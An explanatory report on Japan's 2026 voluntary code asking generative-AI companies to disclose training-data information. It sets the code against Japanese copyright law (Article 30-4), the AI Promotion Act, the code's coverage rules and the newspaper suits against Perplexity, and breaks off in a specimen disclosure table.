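# Japan's 2026 Principles Code on Generative AI, Intellectual Property and Training-Data Disclosure

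## What did Japan adopt on August 25, 2026?

On August 25, 2026, the Japanese government adopted a voluntary code for companies that build generative AI (software that produces text, images, program code and similar content) or offer it to the public. The code covers intellectual property, particularly how much these companies disclose about the data used to train their models. The Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Secretariat (the Secretariat), an office of Japan's Cabinet Office, drafted it. Kimi Onoda, the minister for intellectual property strategy, presented it at a press conference that day, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). The official text is in Japanese. The English version, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, is a provisional translation, and a notice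 on every page disclaims responsibility for its content.

The Code contains three principles. Under Principle 1, a company publishes on its website an outline of its models, its training data, the programs that gathered the data and its safeguards for intellectual property. Under Principle 2, it tells a person who is in or preparing for legal proceedings over a work whether a given web address is in the training data. Under Principle 3, it answers a similar question from a user who notices that something they generated with its system resembles content found elsewhere.

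A company that prefers not to follow a principle can publish its reasons instead. In *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社*, Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that the Secretariat opened filing on October 26 and that five businesses filed that day. Akinai also reports Onoda's hope that the Code will make people feel safe using generative AI, so that more of them use it and wider use advances its development.

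### Where training data comes from

A developer builds a language model by running a training program over a very large collection of text. The program has the model predict the next word of a passage, compares the prediction with the real word, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction closer. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Image and music models differ in the details, but they also depend on large collections of existing examples. In each case, the collection is called the training data. Developers also hold back a smaller collection, the validation data, to test the model on material that wasn't used to adjust it. People who question a company under the Code can ask about both collections.

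Much of this material comes from the web. Crawlers are programs that automatically visit web pages, copy their content and follow their links to other pages. A website owner can post a file called robots.txt listing which pages crawlers may visit, but a crawler's operator can ignore the file and download everything anyway. A paywall is harder to bypass because the site withholds the full page until the visitor pays. Neither measure protects copies of a manga or film that someone else has posted on a pirate site, which the owner doesn't control. Under Principle 1, companies report whether their crawlers respect paywalls and robots.txt, and whether they try to avoid pirate sites.

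Developers also train on data that they did not crawl themselves. The Code lists private third-party datasets, which a developer might buy or license, and public datasets, which anyone can download. It also lists synthetic data, generated by a computer program, often another AI model. A developer that uses someone else's dataset may never have visited the pages in it and may have no list of their addresses, which can make it hard to tell whether a particular page is included.

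Principle 1 of the Code also lists the types of data used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so a company that follows it would mention them too. In RAG, a system searches a store of documents or the web when a user asks something, and adds what it finds to the text the model works from. This data is not training data in the strict sense, because the model's internal numbers don't change. A newspaper article can therefore shape a chatbot's answer without having been part of its training.

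### Why rights holders ask and companies hesitate

A rights holder, meaning a person or company that owns copyright or another intellectual property right in a work, can see what a model produces but has little means of finding out what went into it. Kyodo News's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, published in Japan Today, describes a typical case in which someone finds AI-generated content online that resembles their own work and starts preparing to sue. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, since two illustrators can draw similar characters without either having seen the other's. Copying becomes much more likely if the developer collected the page where the original appeared. Other people want disclosure for its effect before any dispute starts. The Cabinet Office's *パブリックコメントで寄せられた主な意見* (2026) includes public comments on the draft from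 people who hold this view. In response to businesses that call this level of disclosure pointless, one commenter argued that it is a perfectly good deterrent. Another held that an AI cannot be considered trustworthy if its developer is unable to disclose what data it used and how it collected them.

Companies have commercial reasons to stay vague, since a competitor would like to know which sources a developer chose and with whom it signed contracts. The Secretariat allowed for this in its sample disclosures, the Cabinet Office's *概要開示対象事項 具体例*, where an imaginary company declines to name the firm from which it licensed a model, citing a confidentiality clause and the importance of the matter to its business. Companies also have security concerns. The software industry group BSA, in its *「生成 AI の適切な利活用等に向けた…」に関する意見* (2026), welcomed wording in the revised draft that makes clear companies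 need not disclose trade secrets or sensitive security information. Disclosure also adds paperwork, and a business lobby, the Japan Association of New Economy, asked in its *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた…提出意見案* (2026) for permission to use the reports that listed companies already file instead of a new format. Finally, disclosure can create legal risk, because a company that confirms a page is in its data gives a potential plaintiff evidence.

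### A code without legal force

The Code is soft law, meaning official guidance that states what the government expects but that no court or agency can enforce directly. It is not a statute and carries no penalty. On August 18, an official of the Secretariat presented the revised draft to the expert panel, the Cabinet Office study group under Toshiya Watanabe that reviewed the drafts. The official described the Code as soft law and nothing more, according to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026). However, Onoda told reporters on August 25 that the government would "respond appropriately, including considering taking further measures depending on the situation."

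Under the code's "comply or explain" method, a company either follows a principle or publishes its reasons for not following it. The drafters borrowed the method from corporate governance, where Japan has used it for about a decade. The government drew up a Stewardship Code for institutional investors, such as pension funds, in February 2014, and a Corporate Governance Code for listed companies took effect in June 2015, according to the Financial Services Agency's *コーポレートガバナンス改革推進の経緯*. The method is meant to allow for differences between firms, since a single rule seldom suits them all. After the Corporate Governance Code was revised in July 2026, the agency's *コーポレートガバナンス・コードの改訂について* (2026) reminded company heads that they may skip a principle that does not fit their circumstances if they explain why in sufficient detail. It added that careful explanations help the dialogue with investors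 even when a company does comply.

The method may lose some of its force when applied to AI. If a company's explanation is feeble, a shareholder can vote against the directors or sell the shares, whereas an illustrator unhappy with an AI company can complain in public, stop using the product, or go to court under the ordinary law. The drafters rely on reputation to compensate for this, hoping that the market will reward good practice. The Secretariat publishes a list of the companies that have accepted the Code, with links to their disclosures. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (2026), in *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード*, seminar material for corporate legal departments, argues that this list makes the Code hard to ignore, because customers and business partners can see where a company stands. That is plausible for a firm selling AI tools to cautious Japanese corporations, but less obviously true of a consumer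 chatbot with a worldwide audience.

Companies first decide for themselves whether to accept the Code, a step that news accounts tend to omit. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reported that the government will ask companies that refuse to comply to explain themselves, and Kyodo reported much the same. But a company that never accepts the Code has explained nothing, and the Code gives nobody the power to make it explain.

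### The AI Promotion Act

The Code's nearest thing to a legal basis is the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), Japan's general law on the research, development and use of AI. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on May 28, 2025, and it came fully into force on September 1. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* gives the government's two reasons for the law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people were uneasy about the risks. The law addresses both problems but clearly emphasizes the first. The Cabinet Office's English summary, *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, sets the goal of making Japan the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI."

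The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), has chapters on general provisions, basic measures, a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters, but none on penalties. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government measures, and Article 16 lets the state give guidance and advice to a business that falls short of its obligations. The state may also publish that business's name if it thinks this necessary, as Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the Japanese government prefers to promote voluntary steps by business because it thinks rigid rules written in advance go out of date quickly in a field like AI and may hold back innovation.

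The Code invokes the "spirit" of the Act but cites none of its articles, even though the Japan Association of New Economy asked the government in January 2026 to specify which provision the draft was based on. Nothing in the Code makes refusing to follow it a breach of the Act.

The Act itself may soon become stricter. On November 27, 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the state's powers and introduce penalties, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026). The new duty Jiji describes would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji doesn't mention copyright or training data, so for now the bill is weak evidence that the Code will soon become enforceable.

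The Code does not change copyright law. The Copyright Act still determines whether a developer may train on a protected work without permission. The main provision is Article 30-4, which permits the use of works for purposes such as data analysis without the owner's consent, unless the use causes unreasonable harm.

### What companies do not have to reveal

A week before the adoption, when the expert panel broadly approved the draft, Jiji Press published an English-language story titled *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026), although its text described a nonbinding code. By August 25 Jiji had correctly changed the verb to "urges", but "disclose learning data" could still make readers think that companies will open their datasets for inspection, which the Code does not call for.

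Principle 1 calls for an outline, and the Secretariat's samples show how general it can be. Under architecture, a company might write just "Transformer architecture", the basic design behind most language models. Under hardware, it might give the memory that a suitable graphics processor needs. The items on training data are mostly categories: what types of data the company used, whether any was crawled or came from third parties, and whether any was synthetic and for what purpose. A novelist could read such an outline and still not know whether the developer had used a particular novel.

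Under Principles 2 and 3, people can send a company disclosure requests, which go into more detail but cover a narrow area. The person asking supplies a web address or a similar pointer, and the company says whether its data contain it, if it can easily check. A footnote to Principle 2 generally excludes questions about whether a work itself is in the data, regardless of where it was copied from. Amber V and Kyodo therefore describe the requests too broadly, as a way to learn whether copyrighted works are in the training data. Principle 2 has the company respond to the person who asked, who must promise to use the answer only for the purpose stated in the request, so Jiji's statement that companies "will make public" their answers also goes too far.

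The overview and each of the three principles also state that the code does not compel anyone to disclose trade secrets or information about safety and security. But when a disclosure request involves a possible trade secret, the Cabinet Office expects the company to consider the request sincerely, and to consult, before it refuses.

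## Does Japanese copyright law already allow training on copyrighted works?

Japanese copyright law mostly allows such training. Since January 1, 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let developers copy works to train a model without asking or paying the owners, even for commercial purposes. The permission has limits, but whether a developer has stayed within them often depends on facts that outsiders can't see.

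Developers need an exception to copyright because training involves copying, which the law normally reserves to the copyright owner. Downloading pages, cleaning them up and storing them in a dataset can each produce a copy. A person needs no exception to learn by reading a novel or remembering a drawing, because the law doesn't reserve those acts to the owner.

The fullest official reading of the article is the Agency for Cultural Affairs' *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* (General Understanding on AI and Copyright). A subcommittee of the agency's advisory council completed it on March 15, 2024. The thirteen members were eight academics, four practising lawyers and a judge from the Tokyo District Court's intellectual property division. They acknowledged that interpretation is up to the courts and that their own reading is not binding. But Japan had so few judgments on generative AI that they thought waiting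 for more would leave everyone uncertain about the law.

### What Article 30-4 permits

The Diet passed Article 30-4 in May 2018, in a package of exceptions written with big data and AI in mind. The council had considered a general clause like American fair use, under which judges weigh each use on its facts, but preferred several narrower provisions graded by how much a use could harm copyright owners. Article 30-4 belongs to the category for uses that normally cause no harm. Japan has had an exception for text and data mining (computer analysis of large collections of material) since 2009, according to *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* by Tatsuhiro Ueno, who sat on the subcommittee.

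Japan's *Copyright Act* (1970), in the government's English version on Japanese Law Translation, lets a person exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if the purpose is neither to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments" it expresses nor to let someone else enjoy them. Enjoyment here means the intellectual or emotional satisfaction people get from reading, watching or listening. Copyright lets owners charge people who want that satisfaction, but a company that copies a painting to test a new printer isn't seeking it. According to *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes*, the theory is that such copying falls outside the inherent scope of copyright because it doesn't deprive owners of a chance to be paid. This theory is easier to accept for a printer test than for a model that goes on to produce pictures for the copyright owners' customers.

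One of the three typical cases the article lists is data analysis, defined as the "extraction, comparison, classification, or other statistical analysis" of the words, sounds, images or other elements of a large number of works. The General Understanding counts AI training as data analysis. The limit to what is "necessary" hardly restricts developers, because deep learning needs so much data that the subcommittee did not consider volume alone excessive. The words "in any way" cover both making a dataset and giving it to another company. However, if someone later uses the copies to enjoy the works, Article 49 treats that as a new reproduction, which needs its own justification.

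Under the proviso at the end of the article, the exception does not apply if the use "would unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. The subcommittee's test is whether the copying competes with the owner's market for the work or closes off a way of selling it in the future.

Japanese law may not govern a particular training run. According to the General Understanding, it is more likely to apply if the program that collects the data runs on a server in Japan. For output, the factors it gives are whether the model runs in Japan and whether the service sends its output to users there. A company that collects data and trains entirely in the United States may therefore be unable to rely on Article 30-4 for the training, but Japanese law may still apply to what its chatbot shows users in Japan.

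### Where the permission runs out

A developer loses the Article 30-4 exception if even one of its purposes is enjoyment of the works it copies. The subcommittee's main example is deliberate overfitting, in which a developer trains a model so heavily on particular works that it reproduces them. The harder case is a small extra round of training on one artist's pictures, which lets a model imitate that artist. Imitating a style is not infringement, because copyright protects only creative expression and style counts as an idea. But one artist's pictures may share more than a style, such as a recurring character drawn in a particular way, and training meant to bring out that shared expression falls outside the exception. The developer's stated intention isn't decisive. A few near-copies in the output would not normally prove that the developer wanted them, but remarkably frequent ones are evidence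 that it did, unless users were deliberately asking for them.

Many illustrators worry more that AI will produce so many pictures in their style that nobody will need to hire them. The subcommittee did not think this loss of work triggers the proviso if the pictures share no creative expression with the originals. Some participants disagreed and argued that the "interests" in the proviso could cover more than the losses that count as infringement. If a court adopted their view, much more training would be unlawful.

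The agency's standard example of unreasonable prejudice is copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. Suppose a newspaper publishes articles on its website and also charges companies for an API, which lets their programs fetch the same articles in an organised form. Article 30-4 may not protect a developer that avoids the fee by scraping the website, if what it copies includes a creative part of the database.

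This example also explains the legal effect of robots.txt. A website can't opt out of training simply by posting an objection, because an owner's objection does not by itself take a work outside the exception. But if a site blocks AI crawlers and its owner has a record of selling databases or licences, one can infer that the owner plans to sell a database containing the blocked material. A developer that gets round the block would then be damaging a future sale. The subcommittee pointed to the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*, which block crawlers and sell access separately.

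*「AIと著作権に関する考え方について（素案）」に対する意見* (2024), a comment on the draft, hosted on Meiji University's website, cited this chain of inference as a case where the subcommittee had gone too far into hypothetical disputes that courts should decide on real facts. By contrast, the Japan Association of New Economy praised the draft that year and remarked that many AI developers respect robots.txt anyway. The General Understanding records the opinion that any prejudice would be to the database and not to the individual works inside it. On that view, a newspaper could object to the scraping of its archive, but a freelance photographer whose pictures are in the archive could not. An illustrator with a small portfolio site and no database to sell has a weaker basis for objecting than either.

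RAG needs separate treatment because its purpose is often to show people the material. A company preparing documents for RAG typically copies them and converts them into vectors, lists of numbers that help a computer find relevant passages. Article 30-4 can cover this if the company does not intend the answers to reproduce the documents' creative expression. If the company does intend that, it must rely on Article 47-5, which allows minor use of published works alongside search results or the results of data analysis. Whether a use is minor depends on how much of the work appears, what share of the whole that is and how accurately the service displays it. The use must also be incidental to the search or analysis. A service whose answers mainly deliver an article's text needs the copyright owner's permission.

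Article 47-5 also excludes anyone who makes such use of a work knowing that it was put online illegally. Article 30-4 has no such clause, so training on pirated copies is not automatically unlawful. The subcommittee accepted that developers often can't tell whether a copy is authorised, but wrote that those who know a site hosts pirated works should strictly refrain from collecting data there. In its view, a developer that does so anyway is more likely to share liability if its model later produces infringing output. One recorded opinion was that knowingly using pirated copies also makes the proviso more likely to apply to the training itself.

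The agency built on this reading in *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス*, published on July 31, 2024, which suggests practical steps each group involved can take to reduce legal risk or protect its own rights. The agency's August 2024 seminar material, summarised in English by AXIES, an association of Japanese universities, again places intentional overtraining outside the exception. The subcommittee did not call for an amendment to the Copyright Act. It committed to reviewing its position as disputes accumulate and as technology and foreign law change, and it left the treatment of performers' voices for later discussion.

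### When a model's output infringes

Article 30-4 covers the copies a developer makes for training, but not generated pictures or text that reproduce somebody's work. To decide whether such output infringes copyright, the General Understanding applies similarity and reliance, the two tests that Japanese courts already use for works made by people.

Under a 2001 Supreme Court judgment, two works are similar if someone looking at the later one can directly perceive the essential features of the earlier one's expression. A shared idea, fact or commonplace phrase isn't enough. Reliance means that the later work draws on the earlier one. If two people independently arrive at the same drawing, neither infringes. Courts infer reliance from whether the artist had a chance to see the earlier work and from how close the two works are.

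Generative AI complicates this inference, because the person typing the prompt may never have seen a work that the model trained on. The subcommittee's answer depends on what the user knew and what the data contained:

- If the user knew the work, for instance because they uploaded it or typed its title, there is reliance.
- If the user didn't know it but the training data included it, a court would normally presume reliance.
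- If the user didn't know it and the data did not include it, the resemblance is a coincidence and nobody has infringed.

A user can rebut the presumption by showing that technical safeguards, such as an output filter, stop the model from reproducing what it trained on. One recorded opinion is that a filter shows only that the user wasn't careless, since the model did learn from the work.

Training data can therefore decide a case for either side. An artist wants to show that the work was in the data, and an accused user wants to show that it wasn't. Either may sometimes be able to get a court to order the developer to produce the evidence. This evidence isn't always necessary, because a very close resemblance can establish reliance without it.

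The user who generated the output is normally the infringer. A developer or service provider is more likely to share responsibility if its system often produces infringing material, or if it knows that near-copies are likely and does nothing to prevent them. Good safeguards make it less likely to be liable, even if a user deliberately prompts the system to produce a copy. A court can order an infringer to stop regardless of fault, but damages require intent or negligence. A user who acted innocently may still have to pay the equivalent of a licence fee. Courts could also order a developer to remove a work from a dataset it is likely to reuse. They would rarely order it to destroy a model, because most models are not copies of the works they were trained on, but they could do so if a model is so prone to producing near-copies that it counts as one.

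### An illustrator finds a near-copy

Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing of a fox delivering letters in the snow, with a note forbidding AI training. A developer's crawler, running on a server in Japan, copies the page to train a general-purpose image model. Months later, the illustrator finds an almost identical fox on a poster in an online shop. The seller made the poster with that model by typing a short description, and says they had never seen the original.

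The crawling and training were lawful despite the note, and the illustrator sells no database that the developer could have undercut. The model could also lawfully produce other foxes with letters in the same soft watercolour style. The poster, however, may well be unlawful. The private-use exception could have covered a single copy printed for the stranger's own wall, but it does not cover selling posters.

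To stop the sales, the illustrator has to prove that the poster reproduces the creative expression in the drawing, such as the particular face, pose and composition, and that it relies on the drawing. If the two foxes are almost identical, the resemblance may be enough to prove both. If they are only fairly close, the training data matters much more, and a disclosure request under Principle 2 of the Code could help. If the company confirms that the page's address is in its data, the illustrator has good evidence for the presumption of reliance. If it says the address is absent, whether the model learned from the drawing stays partly open, since it may have done so from a copy that a fan reposted elsewhere.

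The illustrator could win damages from the stranger only by proving at least negligence, which is difficult against someone who typed a few words into a popular product. Suing the developer would mean showing, for example, how often its model produces near-copies, and an answer about one web address doesn't help with that. A "yes" from the developer wouldn't make its training illegal either. The illustrator would need evidence that the developer set out to reproduce such drawings, and a single fox on a poster is not enough.

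### The newspapers against Perplexity

The best-known Japanese lawsuits in this area are against Perplexity, a US provider of AI-powered search that answers questions with text drawn from web pages. In August 2025, three companies of the Yomiuri Shimbun group sued Perplexity, and the Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei jointly brought another suit, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). The Yomiuri companies are seeking an injunction and about 2.1 billion yen, according to OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026).

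Asahi and Nikkei sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court on August 26, 2025, seeking an injunction and 2.2 billion yen (about $15 million) each. MLex's *Japan's Nikkei, Asahi newspapers sue Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* (2025) reports their allegation that Perplexity had copied and stored their articles since at least June 2024 and repeatedly displayed the copied material to users. They also allege that it ignored robots.txt and damaged their credibility by attributing inaccurate summaries to them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The copyright claims cover reproduction, adaptation and transmission to the public, and Chambers also lists unfair competition as a ground in the newspapers' litigation. Perplexity disputes the allegations. OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026) described similar suits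 as still under way in May 2026.

An AI-written OECD note describes the Yomiuri case as one about training on paid articles. The other accounts suggest it is about storing articles and reproducing them in answers, which is much closer to RAG. If that is right, the judges will probably have to decide why Perplexity stored the articles and whether its answers go beyond the minor use that Article 47-5 allows. They may also decide the legal consequences of a crawler ignoring robots.txt, which would be useful to both sides of the training debate. But the newspapers could win without the court holding that ordinary training on their articles is unlawful.

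### What the Code adds to the law

The Code does not change this, and none of its three principles lets an owner refuse training or claim a fee. EU law lets owners opt out of commercial text and data mining. Japan has no statutory compensation for training, and the General Understanding argues that such compensation is hard to justify in theory if training does not normally harm the interests that copyright protects. The subcommittee did favour looking at ways to encourage payment through the market. The Diet would need to change the Act to give creators a right to consent and payment.

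People draw opposite conclusions from the breadth of Article 30-4. Supporters of disclosure say this breadth makes the Code necessary. Copyright owners can't refuse training that the exception covers, so their protection lies in its limits. Whether a developer has stayed within those limits depends on facts that it knows and the owner doesn't, such as why it trained on a small set of drawings or whether its crawler got round a block. One of the public comments the Cabinet Office published on the draft called the Code groundbreaking and said rights holders and users had tended to be neglected until then.

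The argument against asking developers to account for this copying is that doing so brings back part of the burden the Diet removed in 2018, when it let them copy without permission. Article 30-4 imposes no duty to notify anyone or keep records. The Japan Association of New Economy argued in 2024 that Japan should make the fullest use of the article's purpose in its economic activity, which helps explain why the lobby later asked what statutory provision the Code was based on. BSA told the government in August 2026 that it supports protecting creators' rights, but that policies to protect them should not needlessly hold back productivity, innovation or Japan's competitiveness.

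Developers that stay well within the limits of Article 30-4 can fairly complain about the paperwork. But the permission to train was always conditional, and copyright owners can't enforce the conditions without some facts about how a developer worked. The Code provides only some of those facts, which is a more awkward problem for its supporters. Confirmation that a web address is in the training data helps an owner prove reliance, and a published policy on robots.txt and pirate sites lets owners check whether a crawler follows it. Neither shows whether a developer trained its model to reproduce a particular artist's work, which is the clearest way to fall outside Article 30-4.

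## Which companies does the code cover?

Broadly, the Code covers companies that offer generative AI to people in Japan, whether they built the system themselves or put someone else's into their own product. Companies that use AI only internally are not covered, and neither are many that build or run a system for a single business customer. The boundaries are unclear in places, and nobody rules on doubtful cases.

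### Developers, providers and the public

A generative AI developer is whoever builds a generative AI system and in substance provides it to the public. A generative AI provider is whoever offers the public a service with such a system built into an application, a product, an existing system or a business process. Google is both, because it trains its Gemini models and runs a chatbot on them. A travel agency that uses a licensed model for the trip planner on its website is only a provider. A provider that can't answer a disclosure request should name the company that developed the model.

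Both definitions depend on what "public" means, and the Cabinet Office's English version is misleading. It defines the public as "unspecified individuals or specific groups", which would include almost any customer. The Japanese wording in the August 18 draft means unspecified people, or a large number of specified people. A website open to anyone therefore serves the public. A service with fifty thousand registered subscribers also does, even though the company knows their names, but a tool for the five partners of a law firm doesn't. The Code doesn't say how many specified people count as a large number.

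The Code's definition of a developer covers individuals as well as corporations, whatever their purpose. A university that posts a model for free download is a developer, and so is a hobbyist who builds an image generator and puts it online. An earlier draft exempted open-source developers, but the Secretariat deleted that exemption. An individual might still have trouble getting onto the public list of companies that accept the Code. According to the Secretariat's filing form, its staff first check that the applicant is in business, which a hobbyist may not be.

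The code does not cover people who only use generative AI. The shop that sold the fox poster did not offer the public a system that makes pictures, so the illustrator could send a disclosure request to the developer but not to the shop.

### Contractors and researchers

The Code normally leaves out a firm that does only part of the work on an AI system and hands the result to the developer or provider that commissioned it. Such a firm might buy, gather or clean data, train or test the model, connect a finished system to a client's software, or help to keep it running. The consultation draft of December 2025 was broader and counted as a developer anyone who built a system and provided "all or part" of it to the public.

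A contractor loses the exclusion if it in substance provides the system to the public itself. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe therefore advises contractors to settle in writing whether they are delivering a product to a client or running a service under their own name.

Rights holders may therefore be unable to question the firm that ran the crawler. They have to go to the developer that used the data. Under Principle 1, that developer should at least state whether it used other companies' crawlers, and which ones.

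The code also excludes laboratories that develop a model but offer nothing to the public. If a research institute releases its model, it counts as a developer like any other.

### Systems built on a customer's own data

Many companies run an assistant that answers employees' questions from internal documents. The Code does not cover the supplier of such a system if the system is specialised using only data that one company or person holds, and if only that data holder, or a limited circle it chooses, may use it. The exclusion also applies, on similar terms, when a corporate group or an association pools its members' data, as long as the members that supplied the data agreed to its use. Watanabe recommends getting that agreement in writing and warns that a company can lose the exclusion by mixing in outside data or opening the system to more people.

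A system for a whole industry is different. Its supplier may well be covered, even if all its customers are businesses in the same trade. The Code illustrates these rules with imaginary companies:

| Company | What it does | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Each offers a general-purpose system to the public | Yes |
| B | Licenses A's system and tailors it to C's internal work, using C's data | No, if the system generates only from C's data |
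| C | Offers the resulting system, for example as a chatbot, only to its own customers | No |
| E | Licenses D's system, adapts it to industry X and supplies it to F, G and H | Yes, but only for what E added |
| An unnamed firm | Builds a system for industry X from data supplied by I, J, K and L, and provides it to those four | No, if the system generates only from their data |

The source of the data can explain why the code covers E but not the unnamed firm, even though both sell to a handful of companies in one industry. I, J, K and L supplied everything that went into their specialised system, so they have little to ask about it. F, G and H don't necessarily know what E added to D's general model, and neither does a rights holder whose work E may have used.

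The condition that a system generates only from the customer's data is hard to take literally. B starts from A's general-purpose model, which may have learned to write from a large part of the web, and tailoring the model does not remove what it learned. Watanabe advises care even with an ordinary RAG system, because the underlying model still helps to compose the answer. On a strict reading, B would fail the condition in the example meant to show that B is outside the code. It makes more sense to read the condition as a limit on what B contributes. B may add no outside data and must set the system up to draw its content from C's documents, while A is responsible for the general model.

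The Code similarly divides responsibility between E and D. E accounts for its own layer, such as extra training data, a store of documents for RAG or an output filter, on the assumption that D will account for the rest. But D may never accept the Code, in which case a rights holder would learn nothing about the underlying model even if E described its additions in full. Watanabe suggests that firms in E's position check what their supplier has disclosed and refer to it in their own statements.

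The exclusion for a customer's own data also depends on who holds the data, even if someone else owns the copyright. Suppose a publisher holds thousands of drawings by freelance illustrators and has a contractor use them to adapt an image generator for the publisher's staff. The Code appears to cover neither the publisher nor the contractor, because the publisher supplied the data and only its staff use the system. The illustrators keep any rights they have under copyright law and their contracts, but under the Code they would have nobody to ask about that use of their drawings.

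### Systems unlikely to infringe

The Code also excludes industry-specific systems that are very unlikely to generate anything that infringes someone's rights. It describes two kinds of output that such a system would produce "at an extremely high frequency". The first is output in which nobody can directly perceive the creative expression of an existing work, a standard that resembles the courts' test for similarity. The second is output that contains only statistics, inferences or similar information for making decisions.

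Watanabe thinks credit scoring, demand forecasting and fault detection qualify fairly easily, because they produce numbers or classifications. Qualifying would be much harder for a business tool that writes text or program code. Even a system that only occasionally reproduces creative expression may not qualify, because the Code sets the frequency so high.

### What the expert panel asked

According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, several members of the expert panel found these exclusions hard to follow when they reviewed the revised draft on August 18. Atsushi Okada welcomed the added flexibility, which he thought would reassure AI companies, but found the logic unclear. He asked whether the "limited circle" of users was an interpretation of "public" or a separate exception made for policy reasons.

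The answer could matter a lot to a company like C. If the phrase interprets "public", a limited circle should mean a small number of specified people, and a phone company with ten million customers could not offer them a chatbot and stay outside the code. If the phrase is a separate exception, the phone company could. The text supports both readings. The drafters introduced the passage as a clarification, which suggests that it only explains the definition. But, as Okada pointed out, the example of C sets no limit on the number of customers. Tatsuhiro Ueno, the copyright scholar, took the phrase to mean much the same as "specified" persons. The Secretariat answered their other questions but, according to the minutes, not this one, and the adopted version keeps the phrase. A company with a large customer base would be unwise to rely on C's example alone.

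Okada and Ueno also asked why the exclusion for low-risk systems applies only to those built for a particular industry. Ueno argued that if a low risk of infringement justifies leaving a system out, the same reasoning should apply to a service for the general public that almost never produces infringing content. The Secretariat replied that it had drawn up the exclusion in response to needs it heard about in its consultations. It feared that the Code would protect too little without the limit to particular industries. When Ueno pressed the point, officials repeated that the limit governs the whole passage, which means the Code covers a general chatbot however good its filters are.

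Ueno's argument is more consistent, but the Secretariat had a practical reason to resist it. Nobody checks a company's assessment of its own filters, so if the exclusion were open to everyone, the developer of a popular image generator could declare its output safe and leave the Code altogether. People who doubted that declaration would then lose the disclosures they needed to test it.

Two members also raised concerns about how the Code would treat physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. Takenaka had worried that the Code would extend to data for such systems, even though a robot arm is unlikely to infringe copyright. Takenaka said that two industry bodies had shared this concern in their public comments, and was satisfied with the revised draft. Tamura was less satisfied, and asked why, if the drafters had robots in mind, the exclusion should depend on a robot being built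 for one industry. Tamura argued that more general-purpose machines would be a welcome direction for innovation.

The Secretariat answered that companies are developing physical AI industry by industry, so the exclusion fits the work they are doing now. It added that it had defined low-risk output quite broadly and wanted to keep companies from using the exclusion as a loophole. Tamura accepted the explanation without changing position. A maker of warehouse robots therefore has a good case for being outside the Code, while the maker of a household robot that can cook, clean and fold laundry has a weaker one, assuming its system counts as generative AI. The Secretariat said it would consider such machines when it revises the Code.

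Okada expected companies to ask many questions about the exclusions and suggested publishing the useful answers as an FAQ. The Secretariat agreed to work on one, and the panel's chair, Toshiya Watanabe, said the FAQ should answer the questions members had raised that day. The National Diet Library's notice of the August 25 publication lists the Code and the sample disclosures but no FAQ, and there is no clear sign that one has been published since.

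Until one appears, companies must classify themselves. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe advises them to do this for each product, since the Code may cover an app a company sells but not its internal assistant, and to check again whenever they offer a product to new users. The filing form has no place for a company to state which category it thinks it belongs to, or to record that it considers itself excluded. A company that considers itself excluded doesn't file, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that the Code covers but that has decided to ignore it.

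### Companies outside Japan

The code covers a company with no head office or main office in Japan if it provides its system or service to Japan, which includes any case where Japanese nationals can use it. Watanabe explains that the company doesn't need a Japanese subsidiary or a Japanese-language interface to be covered, so the code applies to most chatbots and image generators that are available worldwide. Perplexity, the US company that the newspapers are suing, is at least a provider under the code.

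In this respect the Code reaches further than Japanese copyright law, which may not govern training done entirely abroad. A Japanese illustrator can therefore send a foreign developer a disclosure request about its training, even if a Japanese court might not apply Japanese law to that training.

The developer can also ignore the request, because the Code has no sanctions. The government still had reasons to include foreign companies. Panel members had repeatedly raised the issue of fair competition, and a code covering only domestic firms would have imposed paperwork on those firms but not on their largest foreign rivals. Including foreign companies may not remove that disadvantage, but it lets customers ask domestic and foreign companies the same question.

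Some foreign companies have reason to take part. Google has a large business in Japan, and people would notice if it were missing from the list. It filed on the first day, Akinai reports, but declined to answer questions about individual web addresses. A small foreign image generator with a few thousand Japanese users can stay off the list unnoticed.

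## What does the code ask companies to publish?

Under Principle 1, a company that accepts the Code publishes an outline of its AI system on its own website. If it can't easily do that, it can send the material to the Cabinet Office to post, Akinai reports. The company should normally review the outline every year and announce any changes.

The outline has seventeen items. Five describe the model, one the data, one the crawlers and one the company's accountability. The other nine are measures to protect intellectual property, and the company reports its status on each. For the level of detail, the Code refers companies to specimen answers that the Secretariat wrote, available in provisional English as the Cabinet Office's *Summary of disclosure items Specific examples*. Officials told the expert panel on August 18 that these specimens also serve as the Code's reference form, according to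 the Cabinet Office's minutes. A disclosure put together from them, shortened and with letters in place of the blanks, looks like this:

| Item | Specimen answer |
|---|---|
| Name | Model X, version 2.1 |
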